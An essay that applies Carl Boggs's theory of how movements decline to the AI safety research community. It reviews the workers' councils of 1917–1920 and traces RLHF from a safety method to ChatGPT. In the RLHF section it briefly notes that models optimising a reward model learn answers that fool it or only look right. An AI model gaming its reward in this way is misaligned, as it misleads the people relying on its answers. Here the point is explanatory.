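# Boggs's three patterns of decline applied to AI safety research communities

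## Boggs's scheme and the AI safety research community

In 1977 the American political scientist Carl Boggs published an essay about left-wing movements that tried to run themselves, from the outset, the way they wanted a future society to run. He called these movements prefigurative and argued that they decline in three ways. In Jacobinism, a central authority takes over the movement. In spontaneism, the movement fails to coordinate and falls apart. In corporativism, its skilled members settle into the institutions they had set out to change.

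AI safety research aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In the early 2000s, a few philosophers and mathematicians worked on it. The field now has philanthropic and government funders, testing organisations, protest campaigns and teams inside the companies that build the most capable AI. Some of its members think it has drifted from its purpose. Boggs's patterns can be used to ask whether it has and, if so, how.

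Boggs's essay deals only with revolutionary politics. Nobody seems to have published work applying his three patterns to AI safety, so the comparison has to be argued case by case.

### The essay and its three patterns

In *Marxism, Prefigurative Communism, and the Problem of Workers' Control* (1977), Boggs argued against the two strategies that dominated the socialist left. Leninism relied on a disciplined party to seize the state. Structural reformism, the strategy of the large Communist and Social Democratic parties in Western Europe, relied on winning elections and changing institutions gradually from within. He thought the followers of both strategies rebuilt the bureaucracy and hierarchy they had promised to abolish, because they had not worked out before gaining power what socialist institutions would look like.

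He contrasted them with a tradition that runs from the nineteenth-century anarchists through the syndicalists (who wanted workers to run industry directly) and the council communists to the New Left of the 1960s. This tradition was prefigurative because a movement's everyday political practice already contained the "social relations, decision-making, culture, and human experience" it ultimately sought. Boggs attributed three concerns to it: fear of rebuilding hierarchy under a new ideology, suspicion that centralised parties and unions do this, and commitment to local, collective bodies that anticipate the future society.

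According to the biographical note to Boggs (2010), in *Gramsci and the New American Movement*, he took part in the New American Movement, a socialist organisation, throughout the 1970s, and his Los Angeles group refused to join the merger that produced the Democratic Socialists of America. He wrote the essay as a partisan trying to work out why his own side keeps losing, which makes it unusually frank about that side's faults.

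The term "prefigurative" caught on among scholars. Uri Gordon, a theorist of anarchism, points out that social theorists introduced it, Boggs among them, in two articles of 1977, and that it did not come from activists themselves. Fians (2022), in *Prefigurative politics*, an encyclopedia entry for anthropologists, uses it for activists who enact within their activism the practices they want for society at large. *Prefigurative politics and social change* keeps Boggs's definition and makes explicit its condition that means and ends must match. It adds that fascist or conservative movements can also be prefigurative, so using the term does not commit anyone to Boggs's politics. Wilson (2026), in *The end of alternative organising*, reports that academics and activists are increasingly rejecting prefiguration.

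A prefigurative movement practises now the social relations and ways of making decisions that it wants in the future society. It is doubtful that AI safety research was ever such a movement, but a group can decline in any of the three ways without meeting the definition.

In Jacobinism, a central authority takes over or suppresses a movement's open assemblies and speaks in their name. Boggs had in mind Russia, where the Bolshevik party took power on behalf of the soviets, the elected councils of workers and others, and then reduced them to carrying out its decisions.

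In spontaneism, a movement declines without anyone taking it over. Localism and a distrust of politics or organisation prevent a common strategy, and the movement's energy runs out. Boggs's example was the factory councils of Turin, which mobilised enormous numbers of people but could not coordinate even with one another.

In corporativism, a skilled group declines through partial success. It wins a say inside existing institutions and stops contesting their direction, as Boggs thought the German factory councils had done after the First World War. The group gains co-management, which gives it a voice in how the enterprise runs but not in the enterprise's purpose or in public policy.

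The patterns are more closely related than their names suggest. Boggs described the Russian and Italian outcomes as products of the same dilemma, since a movement that cannot coordinate will either wither or be taken over by someone who can. His remedy was for coordinating bodies to develop from local ones instead of being imposed from above, though he admitted that no movement had managed this for long.

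Boggs's choice of cases is also a weakness, because nearly all of them end in defeat. He mentions that some Italian base committees formed around 1968 outlived their French counterparts, but he does not ask why. He describes many ways a movement can fail but says little about what a surviving one would look like, so anyone who borrows the scheme has to work that out themselves.

### What corporativism means

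Many readers now learn about the three patterns from a one-sentence summary that circulates in online reference works. The summary represents Boggs fairly on Jacobinism and spontaneism but departs from him on corporativism, which it describes as an oligarchic layer of activists being co-opted and giving up the movement's radical goals to keep its own power. It credits only Boggs's essay.

The essay gives a different account. Boggs relied on the Italian historian Sergio Bologna, who had studied the occupations of the German council members. Most were highly specialised machine workers in medium-sized firms, in industries such as chemicals and toolmaking, where mass production had not yet broken up the craft. For these workers, control of the workplace was bound up with "the struggle to attain or retain professional status", and their councils came to represent one skilled section of the working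 class against the rest. On Bologna's account, they were also the largest and most significant part of the movement, so the skilled group made up much of the rank and file and was not a leadership that had betrayed a radical base.

Some of the summary's language has a basis in the essay. Boggs called the skilled workers' outlook narrow and self-interested. He also wrote of "cooptation", but about Italy, where the government, progressive industrialists and trade unions ended the factory occupations by offering the unions a share in management. The word "oligarchic" does not appear in the essay. It recalls the early twentieth-century sociologist Robert Michels, whose "iron law of oligarchy" holds that organisations end up ruled by a few people at the top. The sociologist Wini Breines connected the two discussions in a 1980 article on the New Left and Michels's law. In *Prefigurative Politics*,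 Lightsey (2017) places her article directly after Boggs in the history of that term. Judging from the vocabulary, the most likely explanation is that somebody paraphrased Boggs with Michels in mind, but Boggs's other 1977 article could have supplied some of the wording.

The mistake probably survived because few people had reason to check it. Scholars adopted Boggs's definition but rarely discussed his account of decline. Lightsey's introduction to the subject, for example, covers the definition and the three concerns but never mentions the patterns.

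The difference matters a good deal for AI safety. A team of safety researchers at an AI company might win the right to examine every model before release, do the job honestly and well, and over some years stop arguing about whether the company should be building such models at all. On Boggs's account this is corporativism, whatever the researchers feel about it. The popular account applies only if someone can show that they fell silent to protect their own power, and evidence of such private motives hardly ever becomes public. Boggs's version depends on a group's position and demands, which outsiders can often see. It is also less insulting, because it allows that sincere people, each acting sensibly, may produce an outcome none of them intended.

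### The research community and its original aims

The AI safety research community consists of the researchers, organisations, forums and funders whose stated aim is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It has no formal membership, and one person may hold several positions in it at once. Some members work at developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at independent groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, or at evaluators such as METR, which test developers' models from outside. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded much of the work. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute joined from 2023.

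Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend, such as developing a method that stops a model from deceiving its user. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs. Plenty of work falls between the two, because a model that follows instructions more faithfully is also a more useful product.

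The community's best-known aim is for progress on AI safety to outpace progress on AI capability. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he called differential technological development. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the institute that became MIRI, applied the idea to AI in 2012, arguing that safety should advance faster than capability so that the first superhuman AI would be safe.

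This standard is demanding and easy to misread. It concerns the ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress. If alignment research doubles while capabilities quadruple, the community has grown but is further from its aim. A count of safety researchers or papers therefore cannot show by itself that things are going well. People can serve the aim either by speeding up alignment or by slowing down capabilities, and much of the community's internal quarrelling is about which to do.

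Not every founding document contains the aim of keeping alignment ahead of capabilities. The open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published in 2015 called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. It did not ask anyone to slow down, which helps explain why people who were building AI could sign it. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building human-level general AI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter also stated that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to influence the outcome. Because these groups never shared one programme, the fair baseline for each is what it said when it was founded. A company that never undertook to keep alignment ahead of capabilities has not drifted by failing to do so, though it may deserve criticism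 for never making that commitment.

A genealogy of the field that appeared online in 2026 gives a rough picture of what happened next. It lists 323 documented events, such as foundings, papers, grants and official statements, involving 129 actors between 2005 and June 2026. Each entry carries a year, an actor, a research direction, a source and the compiler's confidence in it. The compiler sorted the directions into four families:

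- foundations and strategy, which takes in the philosophy of global risk, forecasting and the mathematical theory of idealised agents
- technical safety, which is mostly work on real models
- governance and infrastructure, including policy, training programmes and the building of organisations
- capabilities

Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Researchers' share of events fell from 56% to 29% between the same periods. Industry's share rose to 26%, and government's rose from zero to 24%.

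In this record, work on foundations continued at about the same low level while other activity multiplied. Its 67% share of the early period is six of nine events, and its 6% share of the last period is about five of 82, leaving out grants and other payments. This is a real change in how the community spends its time, but it is compatible with nobody having abandoned the field's founding questions. The compiler warns against relying on the counts at all, because they reflect what was collected rather than how much happened. The recent years received several rounds of detailed searching in primary sources, while the early years rest largely on later retrospectives.

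Reward modelling, one research direction in the genealogy, shows how hard it can be to tell success from absorption. It began as a safety topic in which researchers trained a model to predict which outputs people would approve of, then used those predictions to steer another system. It grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots pleasant to use, and every large developer adopted it. Preprints that match the topic rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and in those same years reward modelling stopped counting as a safety subject. People could call this a victory for alignment research or a gift to capabilities research, and the publication counts don't show which description is right.

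### Testing for each pattern

Takeover, scattering and absorption cover most of the ways an organisation can fall short of its founders' aims. If safety researchers at a company keep quiet, this can be called corporativism; if they resign and go their separate ways, spontaneism; if management closes their team, Jacobinism. A scheme that fits every outcome can't explain why one happened rather than another, so each pattern needs a test that a case could fail.

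Jacobinism applies only if members once settled some question for themselves in an open forum, a central body took that question away from them, and that body went on claiming to speak for them. A board of directors that overrules its staff does not qualify if the staff never had the power to decide. A funder that stops paying for a line of research comes closer, since it can end the work of people it has never met, but the diagnosis is weaker if the funder presents the choice as its own judgement about its own money. The diagnosis is also weaker if members still have forums where they can object and be heard.

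To count as spontaneism, a case must involve several groups that shared a goal and could have acted together, but didn't because they preferred their own projects or disliked politics or organisation as such. The main evidence is the reasons they gave. Evidence that the groups coordinated well but lost to a stronger opponent would count against spontaneism. So would evidence that they disagreed about substance, which is common in AI safety. For example, a researcher who declines to campaign for a law because she thinks it would make things worse is still engaging in politics.

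The corporativism test compares what a skilled group demanded before and after it obtained a formal say in an enterprise. The case fits if the group has stopped making demands about the enterprise's direction (whether to build a system, how fast, under whose authority) but still makes demands about internal procedure. Continued public dissent, refusals to do certain work, and support for binding outside rules count against a fit. If the enterprise later takes away the group's say, what follows should be called a defeat, not corporativism.

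Two complications affect this test in particular. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, so their public silence is weak evidence that they have stopped objecting. Internal documents and later testimony are better evidence. People who never objected to a company's direction are also more likely to join it, so a team can seem less critical than the wider community even if none of its members have changed their minds. The comparison therefore has to follow the same people, or at least the same team, over time.

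Passing one of these tests is not enough to show decline, because a group may have had good reason to change. MIRI began in 2000, under another name, with the aim of bringing about superhuman AI, and turned to the risks around 2005. Measured strictly against its founding goal, all its work on AI safety is drift, but hardly anyone in the field would call that a decline. It is easier to believe that a group revised its aim on evidence, rather than abandoned it, when the group explained the change before it became convenient, lost money or standing because of it, and saw people with no stake in the outcome reach the same view. These signs are not conclusive, since someone who changes her mind about the dangers of AI in the year she joins an AI company may simply be right.

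The remaining check is whether the decline had internal or external causes. Boggs was not consistent about this. He thought the Italian councils failed mainly through their own weaknesses, yet he listed the Hungarian councils of 1956, which the Soviet occupation authorities destroyed within months, among the victims of the same recurring patterns. An army can destroy a well-organised movement as thoroughly as a badly organised one. The equivalent in AI safety is the loss of a funder. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable Future Fund stopped paying grants, and some recipients had to return money. A group that closed for that reason can be counted as a case of spontaneism only if there is separate evidence that it was already failing to coordinate.

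## The workers' councils in Russia, Italy and Germany

Boggs took his three patterns from the workers' councils that spread across Europe at the end of the First World War. A council (*soviet* in Russian) was an assembly of delegates whom workers or soldiers elected directly, factory by factory or unit by unit, and could recall at any time. Most councils grew out of strikes, and some ran towns. Boggs thought they had come closer than anything else to showing what a socialist society would look like, and he wanted to know why none had lasted.

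Boggs covered the three countries in about ten pages and relied on other people's research. Historians who did their own research on the councils confirm much of his account of how the councils worked. Their evidence casts more doubt on his explanations of why the councils failed, especially in Germany.

### Russia

Russian workers first formed soviets during the 1905 revolution, which the tsar's troops put down, and formed them again when the tsar fell in early 1917. Boggs counts more than 140 soviets by March and about 200 a few months later. These figures are probably much too low. Oskar Anweiler's history of the movement, *The Soviets* (1974), cites estimates of 400 in May, 600 in August and 900 in October.

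Boggs thought the movement was weak because it had split into soviets, which handled the general affairs of a town, and factory committees, which dealt with the workplace. The committees were further to the left, and in many plants they threw out the managers and took over. But they left politics to the soviets, whose members came from a wider range of occupations and preferred legal methods. Anweiler's figures support the view that the committees were further left. A conference of Petrograd factory committees that began at the end of May 1917 passed a resolution from the Bolsheviks, the most radical of the large socialist parties, by 297 votes to 21. The first national congress of soviets opened on the day that conference closed, and only 105 of its 1,090 delegates were Bolsheviks. Part of the gap is due to the difference between the capital and the provinces.

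Boggs also thought the soviets never managed to coordinate nationally. He says people discussed a central soviet but could not agree on one. But the soviets had one by the summer. Delegates from 138 local councils met in Petrograd at the end of March, and the June congress, which represented 305 workers' and soldiers' soviets, elected a national executive of more than 250 members. It soon had eighteen departments and employed hundreds of people. Anweiler supports a weaker version of Boggs's claim, that the executive had no legal or practical power over local soviets and many of its resolutions were never carried out.

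This left an opening for a disciplined party. According to Boggs, the Bolsheviks would build a majority in a soviet, set up a revolutionary committee that answered to the party, and act through that committee in the soviet's name. Two moderate socialist parties, the Mensheviks and the Socialist Revolutionaries, led most soviets until late August, when the Bolsheviks gained prestige by helping to stop General Kornilov's attempted coup. The Bolsheviks then won real majorities. The Petrograd soviet passed a Bolshevik motion by 279 votes to 115 on 31 August. Its leaders blamed poor attendance and arranged another vote for 9 September, which they lost by 519 to 414. The Moscow soviets had also sided with the Bolsheviks on 5 September, by 355 to 254. The Bolsheviks seized power in October in the name of assemblies that had voted for them, although Anweiler adds that most peasants' soviets, most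 of the higher soldiers' committees at the front and the soviets of several large cities had not.

The Jacobin takeover came in 1918, when electors lost the power to vote the Bolsheviks out, which they had begun to do. The Bolsheviks' earlier victories in open assemblies do not count as Jacobinism. William Rosenberg (1985), in *Russian Labor and Bolshevik Power after October*, cites research showing that in the spring of 1918 the Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries won popular majorities in every provincial capital that held soviet elections. On 14 June the national executive expelled the Mensheviks and the right wing of the Socialist Revolutionaries and told local soviets to do the same. The official reason was that Socialist Revolutionaries had joined an armed uprising, but the executive also expelled the Mensheviks, who refused to take up arms against the government.

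The left wing of the Socialist Revolutionaries, which had supported the October seizure of power, followed in July after an attempted coup. According to Anweiler, the Communists then kept control by announcing elections at very short notice, removing delegates they disliked, and adding appointed members from the trade unions and the Red Army. Their share of delegates at provincial congresses rose from 52% in the first half of 1918 to 90% in the second. The soviets still met, and the government still ruled in their name, but they had become what Boggs calls "transmission belts", doing little more than passing on the party's decisions.

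Crisis made all this easier to justify. When the Mensheviks demanded free elections and a free press in 1919, the Bolsheviks replied that "in a beleaguered fortress" there could be no "developed democracy". Boggs argues that war and economic collapse strengthened the demand for unity, and that only the party could supply it. But he insists that the party had set its course well before the civil war, because Lenin had only ever seen workers' control as a tactic for weakening the factory owners.

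S. A. Smith (1983), in *Red Petrograd*, gives a different account of the factories. He argues that the Bolsheviks responded to organised workers more than they controlled them, and rejects the idea that the party "cynically manipulated" the factory committees. In his view, organised workers were the greatest power in society until early 1918. Then the war industries collapsed and hundreds of thousands of workers left Petrograd. A contemporary survey of 27 factories in the city attributed nearly half of the fall in productivity to physical exhaustion. The committees had always wanted to keep production going and to make the factory democratic, but they could no longer do both. Most accepted stricter discipline because they saw no alternative. At several plants, workers complained that their committee had ignored a general meeting's demand for new elections.

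Smith's evidence explains why the factory committees gave way. It also shows that elected local leaders restricted democracy in their own plants, which Boggs leaves out. It doesn't explain the expulsions of June 1918. Hunger and exhaustion may have required longer hours and a central fuel supply, but they didn't require barring the Mensheviks from elections they were winning.

### Italy

The Italian councils began in Turin, in the northern region of Piedmont, where Fiat and other firms employed a large, skilled and close-knit workforce. In 1919 the unions' grievance committees in these plants turned into factory councils, and tens of thousands of workers joined them. Antonio Gramsci, who later helped found the Italian Communist Party, started a journal with others to give the movement a theory. They described the councils as the "embryo" of a new workers' state.

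The employers responded in early 1920 with mass lockouts, and troops occupied many of the factories. Workers then began a general strike that, by Boggs's account, involved more than 500,000 people in Piedmont and lasted all of April. They appealed for a general strike across Italy. The leaders of the Socialist Party and its trade union federation were hostile to the councils, and the appeal went unheeded. The strikers ran out of money and returned to work.

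Five months later, stalled wage talks threatened to bring another lockout, and about 600,000 workers occupied more than 200 factories across northern Italy. They kept order and tried to run production themselves. Giovanni Agnelli, the head of Fiat, came close to surrendering his main plant to the occupiers, asking how anyone could build anything "with the help of 25,000 enemies". The occupations spread from Milan, Genoa and Turin to other areas, but the councils never spread beyond Piedmont.

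The prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, ended the occupations without using force. With the unions and the more progressive industrialists, he arranged a settlement called "union control", which formally gave the unions an equal part in managing firms and planning the economy. The workers went back to their jobs. The Fascists took power two years later, and the promise was never kept.

Boggs blames the defeat on localism. Turin's workers were proud of being exceptional and did little to win over the rest of the country. Even within the city they suffered from "factory egoism". He quotes the historian Gwyn Williams, who wrote that each factory "looked to its own defenses, like a militia". The movement could mobilise half a million people but had no central body to decide what they should do next. Once the opportunity passed, its members were back in the institutions they had rejected.

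Spontaneism is the best-described of the three mechanisms, but the Italian case supports it only in part. Boggs says the occupations failed mainly because of "skillful cooptation" by Giolitti and his partners, then says within about a page that the councils' failure to build a mature revolutionary movement had largely internal causes. Both can be true, since an isolated movement is easier to co-opt. But ending a challenge to the owners with an offer of shared management is close to what he calls corporativism in Germany. The April strike also fits spontaneism badly, because the Piedmont workers did ask for help from the rest of the country, and the people who could have organised it refused.

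He also writes that "military defeat" left Italy paralysed. Italy was badly defeated at Caporetto in 1917 but finished the war on the winning side. The slip does little harm to his argument, since the inflation, food shortages and unemployment he describes were real, but it suggests that he was fitting Italy to the pattern of Russia and Germany, where defeat had broken the state.

### Germany

Strikes and mutinies produced hundreds of councils in Germany between 1917 and 1919. Boggs says there were two kinds from the start. One wanted direct workers' democracy and was committed to mass insurrection. The other wanted a better position for workers within the existing management, and it increasingly prevailed after 1919.

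Boggs attributes this to the skilled workers, technicians and engineers who led many of the councils and cared most about their craft and professional standing. They could protect much of that without changing what the firm made or how the wider economy ran. Co-management gave experts a share in running the plant, but a hierarchy based on expertise replaced the old one, and unskilled workers stayed at the bottom. The councils also went on bargaining over wages, which meant accepting that an employer would continue to pay them. Boggs also adopts the French writer André Gorz's argument that experts who defend their professional standing in this way become harder to draw into politics.

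German law eventually took roughly the shape Boggs describes. The Works Councils Act of February 1920, which he does not mention, required a council in every firm with at least twenty employees. The councils had to represent the employees' interests and help the employer achieve the firm's purposes. In *Workers’ Control*, Paul Mattick (1967) wrote that the legal councils became mere appendages of the trade unions, which asserted control over them with the help of employers and the state.

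West Germany revived the arrangement after the Second World War as co-determination. A 1952 law required employers and works councils to collaborate in good faith for the benefit of the enterprise, and barred them from taking industrial action against each other. Workers' representatives could make suggestions, in theory even about the use of profits, but Mattick saw no evidence that managers had acted on any that ran against business interests. As a council communist, he was inclined to judge compromises harshly, but the wording of the law supports his view.

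Corporativism therefore fairly describes where the German councils ended up, but it is a much weaker explanation of their decline, because most of the movement had never wanted what it failed to achieve.

The best evidence comes from a national congress of councils that met in Berlin in December 1918. Slovaronline's *Congress of Workers' and Soldiers' Councils*, a dictionary entry, records that the moderate Social Democrats were by far the largest group among the 514 delegates. Karl Liebknecht and Rosa Luxemburg, the best-known revolutionaries in the country, failed to win seats. The delegates voted 344 to 98 against making the council system the basis of the constitution. They then voted 400 to 50 to set a date for electing a National Assembly, an ordinary parliament. Arthur Rosenberg's *A History of the German Republic* (1936) describes how, a month earlier, Berlin's councils had elected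 the country's first republican government, made up of three Social Democrats and three of the more radical Independent Socialists. Mattick, who regretted the outcome, agreed that the mass of workers wanted both councils and a parliament.

These votes are hard to reconcile with two accounts of the revolution. According to an article in the German weekly Das Parlament, the West German historian Karl Dietrich Erdmann said in 1955 that the only options had been a dictatorship on the Bolshevik model or parliamentary democracy in alliance with conservative forces. East German historians held that the Social Democrats had betrayed a revolution that could have succeeded. But the councils' own delegates rejected council rule by more than three to one, which suggests that Bolshevism was a less immediate prospect than Erdmann supposed and that there was no revolutionary majority for the Social Democrats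 to betray.

Boggs half concedes this. He writes that the prefigurative side of the German movement was feeble from the outset, and that the left's hopes of revolution were never realistic. If so, it is hard to see what the movement declined from. But the same congress also asked the government to begin taking suitable industries, above all mining, into public ownership, and the government did not do it. Moderate delegates therefore had demands about the direction of the economy too, even if they expected a parliament to carry them out. Corporativism would describe those delegates if they later dropped these demands in exchange for seats on works councils, but Boggs does not follow them closely enough to show whether they did.

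The German revolution also provides evidence against his claim about skilled workers. Its most militant organisation was the Revolutionary Stewards, a secret network of shop-floor representatives in Berlin. They were skilled men in the engineering trades who wanted the councils to govern the country. Their main organiser, Richard Müller, was a lathe operator who represented the city's metalworkers. Müller's biographer, Ralf Hoffrogge, credits the network with a series of mass strikes between 1916 and 1918 and calls it the driving force of the revolution.

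*Wild Socialism*, a study of the Berlin councils, suggests a different reason why the radicals lost. It argues that the fall of the monarchy brought a mood of peace and unity in which many workers ignored the differences between the left's opposing tendencies. This revived the Social Democratic Party and its trade unions, which were then able to contain the revolution. On this account, goodwill towards familiar leaders mattered more than professional self-interest.

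Force also mattered. In January 1919 the far left, including the Revolutionary Stewards, rose in Berlin to demand power for the councils. The Weimar Republic's chronology *January 1919* records that Gustav Noske, the Social Democrat in charge of defence, sent in the Freikorps, volunteer paramilitary units, which put down the rising with much bloodshed. Freikorps troops killed Luxemburg and Liebknecht a few days later. A year later, while parliament was debating the works councils bill, police fired on a crowd protesting against it outside the Reichstag and killed 42 people. Boggs mentions none of this in his pages on Germany. The workers who still wanted council rule had been defeated and had not settled for a say in management.

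Co-management also predated the revolution. 1914-1918-online's *Labor (Germany)* (2015) notes that the labour movement received functions in newly founded workers' councils after 1916, as part of the war effort. Some of the councils that Boggs regards as the end of a decline may have been closer to a return to this earlier arrangement.

### How the patterns connect

The three histories began in broadly similar ways. Workers set up local councils during a crisis, but the councils failed to combine before the crisis passed. The outcome then depended on who else was present. In Russia, a disciplined party took over the councils' authority. In Italy, nobody stepped in to lead the councils, and they withered.

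Boggs links these two outcomes but never says exactly how corporativism fits in. The most natural reading is that an established institution offers terms to the members it most needs, and a movement with no common strategy cannot refuse on everyone's behalf. That would fit the skilled workers in Germany. It would also fit Giolitti's offer to the Italian unions, which suggests that the patterns are different endings to one problem more than three separate problems.

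Boggs thought later movements had ended in the same ways. In the Spanish Civil War, anarchist and syndicalist collectives spread quickly through areas with a long tradition of such experiments. Parties in the Popular Front coalition, including the Communists, then dismantled them, arguing that the war against fascism required central control. This repeated the Russian argument about unity. In France in May 1968, action committees, student communes and neighbourhood groups formed in unprecedented numbers. Most soon collapsed because their members distrusted leadership and organisation of any kind.

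Hungary in 1956 fits less well. Most of the Hungarian councils formed during the October uprising, although Boggs says that hundreds of factory committees appeared in the months before it. The council that coordinated factories across Greater Budapest formed ten days after the Soviet invasion. These workers built a common organisation under military occupation, so a lack of coordination can hardly explain why they lost.

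His later examples of corporativism include West Germany and Sweden, where workers took part in management under elaborate legal schemes, Italy and France, where trade unions absorbed the independent councils of the late 1960s, and Communist countries such as Yugoslavia. But the Yugoslav councils had no earlier independence to lose. As Mattick points out, the government itself offered them to the workers after its break with Moscow. They could decide on wages, production plans and investment within limits that the government set, and the director of each enterprise could veto decisions that conflicted with state regulations.

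### Boggs's remedy and his change of mind

Boggs's remedy was coordination that grows out of local bodies. He contrasted it with China under Mao, where the party directed the communes and revolutionary committees from above.

Russia is a difficult case for this remedy, because the soviets more or less followed it. Local soviets sent delegates to regional meetings and then to national ones, and Anweiler describes a federation that grew "from below". A year later the Bolsheviks used that federation's executive to order their rivals expelled. Even when local assemblies create a national body themselves, whoever captures it can use it to control them.

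The soviets' openness made them easier to capture. Electors could replace delegates at any time, so the assemblies followed every shift in opinion, which Anweiler regards as both their strength and their weakness. A party needed to be ahead only when it ended competition. The soviets were also less representative than their reputation suggests. In Moscow, no factory could send more than three deputies, so a plant with 7,000 workers had the same number as one with 1,500. Boggs's remedy specifies where a central body should come from, but it would also need to protect those who lose a vote, for example through elections at fixed times and a right to organise in opposition. He says nothing about such protections.

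He later moved away from the remedy. In 1977 he wrote that a party naturally tends to be "an agency of domination". By 1986 he was arguing that radical movements could achieve little without some control of state institutions. But he also found that the socialist parties of southern Europe had dropped their radical goals in government and weakened the movements that had helped them to win. In a 2010 essay on Gramsci, he criticised the "fragmented, anarchistic spontaneism" of the New Left, which he thought had prevented it from developing a strategy. He preferred what Gramsci called a social bloc, in which many separate movements unite around common aims. He added that his own organisation, the New American Movement, broke up by the early 1980s, when it could no longer sustain so many different outlooks.

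His more recent book *Fugitive Politics*, which is largely about the destruction of the natural environment, goes further and calls for a "new Jacobinism". The movement would begin at the grass roots, but a vanguard would coordinate it from above and be ready to take over the state. Boggs had earlier used "Jacobinism" to name one of the ways movements fail, but here he uses it for a strategy. Gramsci made a similar shift after 1920, when he began to look to the party to supply what the factory councils had lacked.

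Boggs seems to have decided that fragmentation is the greater danger. His judgement deserves some weight because he had spent decades watching movements fail. But he was writing mainly about the American left, where no disciplined party was strong enough to take anything over and fragmentation would naturally look like the main problem. The events of June 1918 raised the question of how members could remove a vanguard that had begun to rule in their name, and Boggs does not answer it in his later view.

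### What three defeats can prove

Russia shows that a party can take over an elected assembly without closing it down. Germany shows that workers can have a legal right to be consulted and still have no influence over a firm's purpose. A single case of each is not enough to establish how often it happens or what causes it.

Boggs studied failed movements almost exclusively, so his essay cannot show that localism destroys movements. That would require comparing the failures with movements that lasted and finding less localism among the survivors. If the survivors were just as parochial, localism would not explain why the others failed.

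Even within Boggs's three countries, the causes he suggests don't match the outcomes. Rosenberg finds in Russia the same narrowing of concern to the individual factory that Boggs finds in Turin, and Boggs himself mentions German councils that wanted little beyond control of single factories. Localism was therefore present in all three countries, yet the movements ended in three different ways. Skill doesn't explain the difference either, since Boggs describes Turin's workers as skilled, and Smith shows that skilled men, especially metalworkers, built the labour movement in Petrograd. Russia does differ from the other two in having a party like the Bolsheviks, but one country is weak evidence for a general rule.

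All three movements also arose out of the same war within about three years, and workers in Germany and Italy took the Russian soviets as a model. The three cases therefore provide less evidence than unrelated movements would.

Anweiler raised a more basic doubt about treating councils as a single type. He warned that writers who do so separate individual events from the conditions that produced them and reduce them to a few formal similarities. He distinguished three types: a council that exercises state power, a council that directs a revolution for a limited time, and a council that represents workers' interests. The Russian soviets developed from one type into another. Many German councils may only ever have been the third type, and if so, they did not decline into representing employees, because that was already their purpose.

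The histories are most useful for showing what kind of evidence is needed. For Russia, the crucial date is June 1918, when electors lost the power to reverse their choice, rather than October 1917, when the party took office with their support. For Germany, the vote of December 1918 matters most because it records what delegates wanted before the law provided for works councils. Someone who applies these labels to an AI company or a charitable funder needs to know both what its members wanted at the outset and whether they could still change course later.

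## Alignment researchers inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The safety researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the closest match in AI to the skilled German workers Boggs described. Both companies need their expertise and pay well for it, but other people decide what the companies build. These researchers would fit Boggs's pattern of corporativism if they had won a say in how their employers make AI and then stopped arguing about whether to make it, or how fast.

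Much more is known about OpenAI than about Google DeepMind, because many of OpenAI's safety staff have left and spoken publicly. At both companies, this history begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers developed for their own reasons.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. Somebody has to define the reward, which is easy for chess and very hard for "be helpful". If a programmer defines it slightly wrong, the system pursues the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the system's behaviour and the developers turn those judgements into the reward.

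In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano of OpenAI, showed that an AI system could learn a task from a small amount of human feedback. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a definition of one, by having a person compare about 900 pairs of short clips and pick the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip.

OpenAI later used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. The procedure had four steps:

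1. The developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may carry on with more questions.
2. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
3. The model gives several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. If it scores two answers $r_A$ and $r_B$, it is predicting that people will prefer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. A lead of one point means 73%.
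4. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. The developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its step 2 version, because a model that chases the score too hard finds answers that fool the reward model.

The reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is true or safe. An answer that only looks right can score as well as one that is right, and the problem gets worse as models are used for work that people can't check.

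Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he had always seen it as a first step. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in what would go wrong if it worked. Once it worked, he wanted to move on to iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to split a hard question into parts they can judge. His colleague Geoffrey Irving wanted to move on to debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Christiano had hoped for a prototype of amplification by the end of 2018, which he later called far too optimistic.

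### From the safety team to ChatGPT

Irving's team at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind. Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members began applying it to OpenAI's products and split off into a separate team, which built InstructGPT. People who compared the outputs preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

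Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, has written a detailed insider's account, *What just happened?* (2026). It traces ChatGPT partly to WebGPT, a project that let a GPT model browse the internet. John Schulman, who was working on WebGPT, persuaded several alignment researchers to join by arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. ChatGPT used much of WebGPT's code. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

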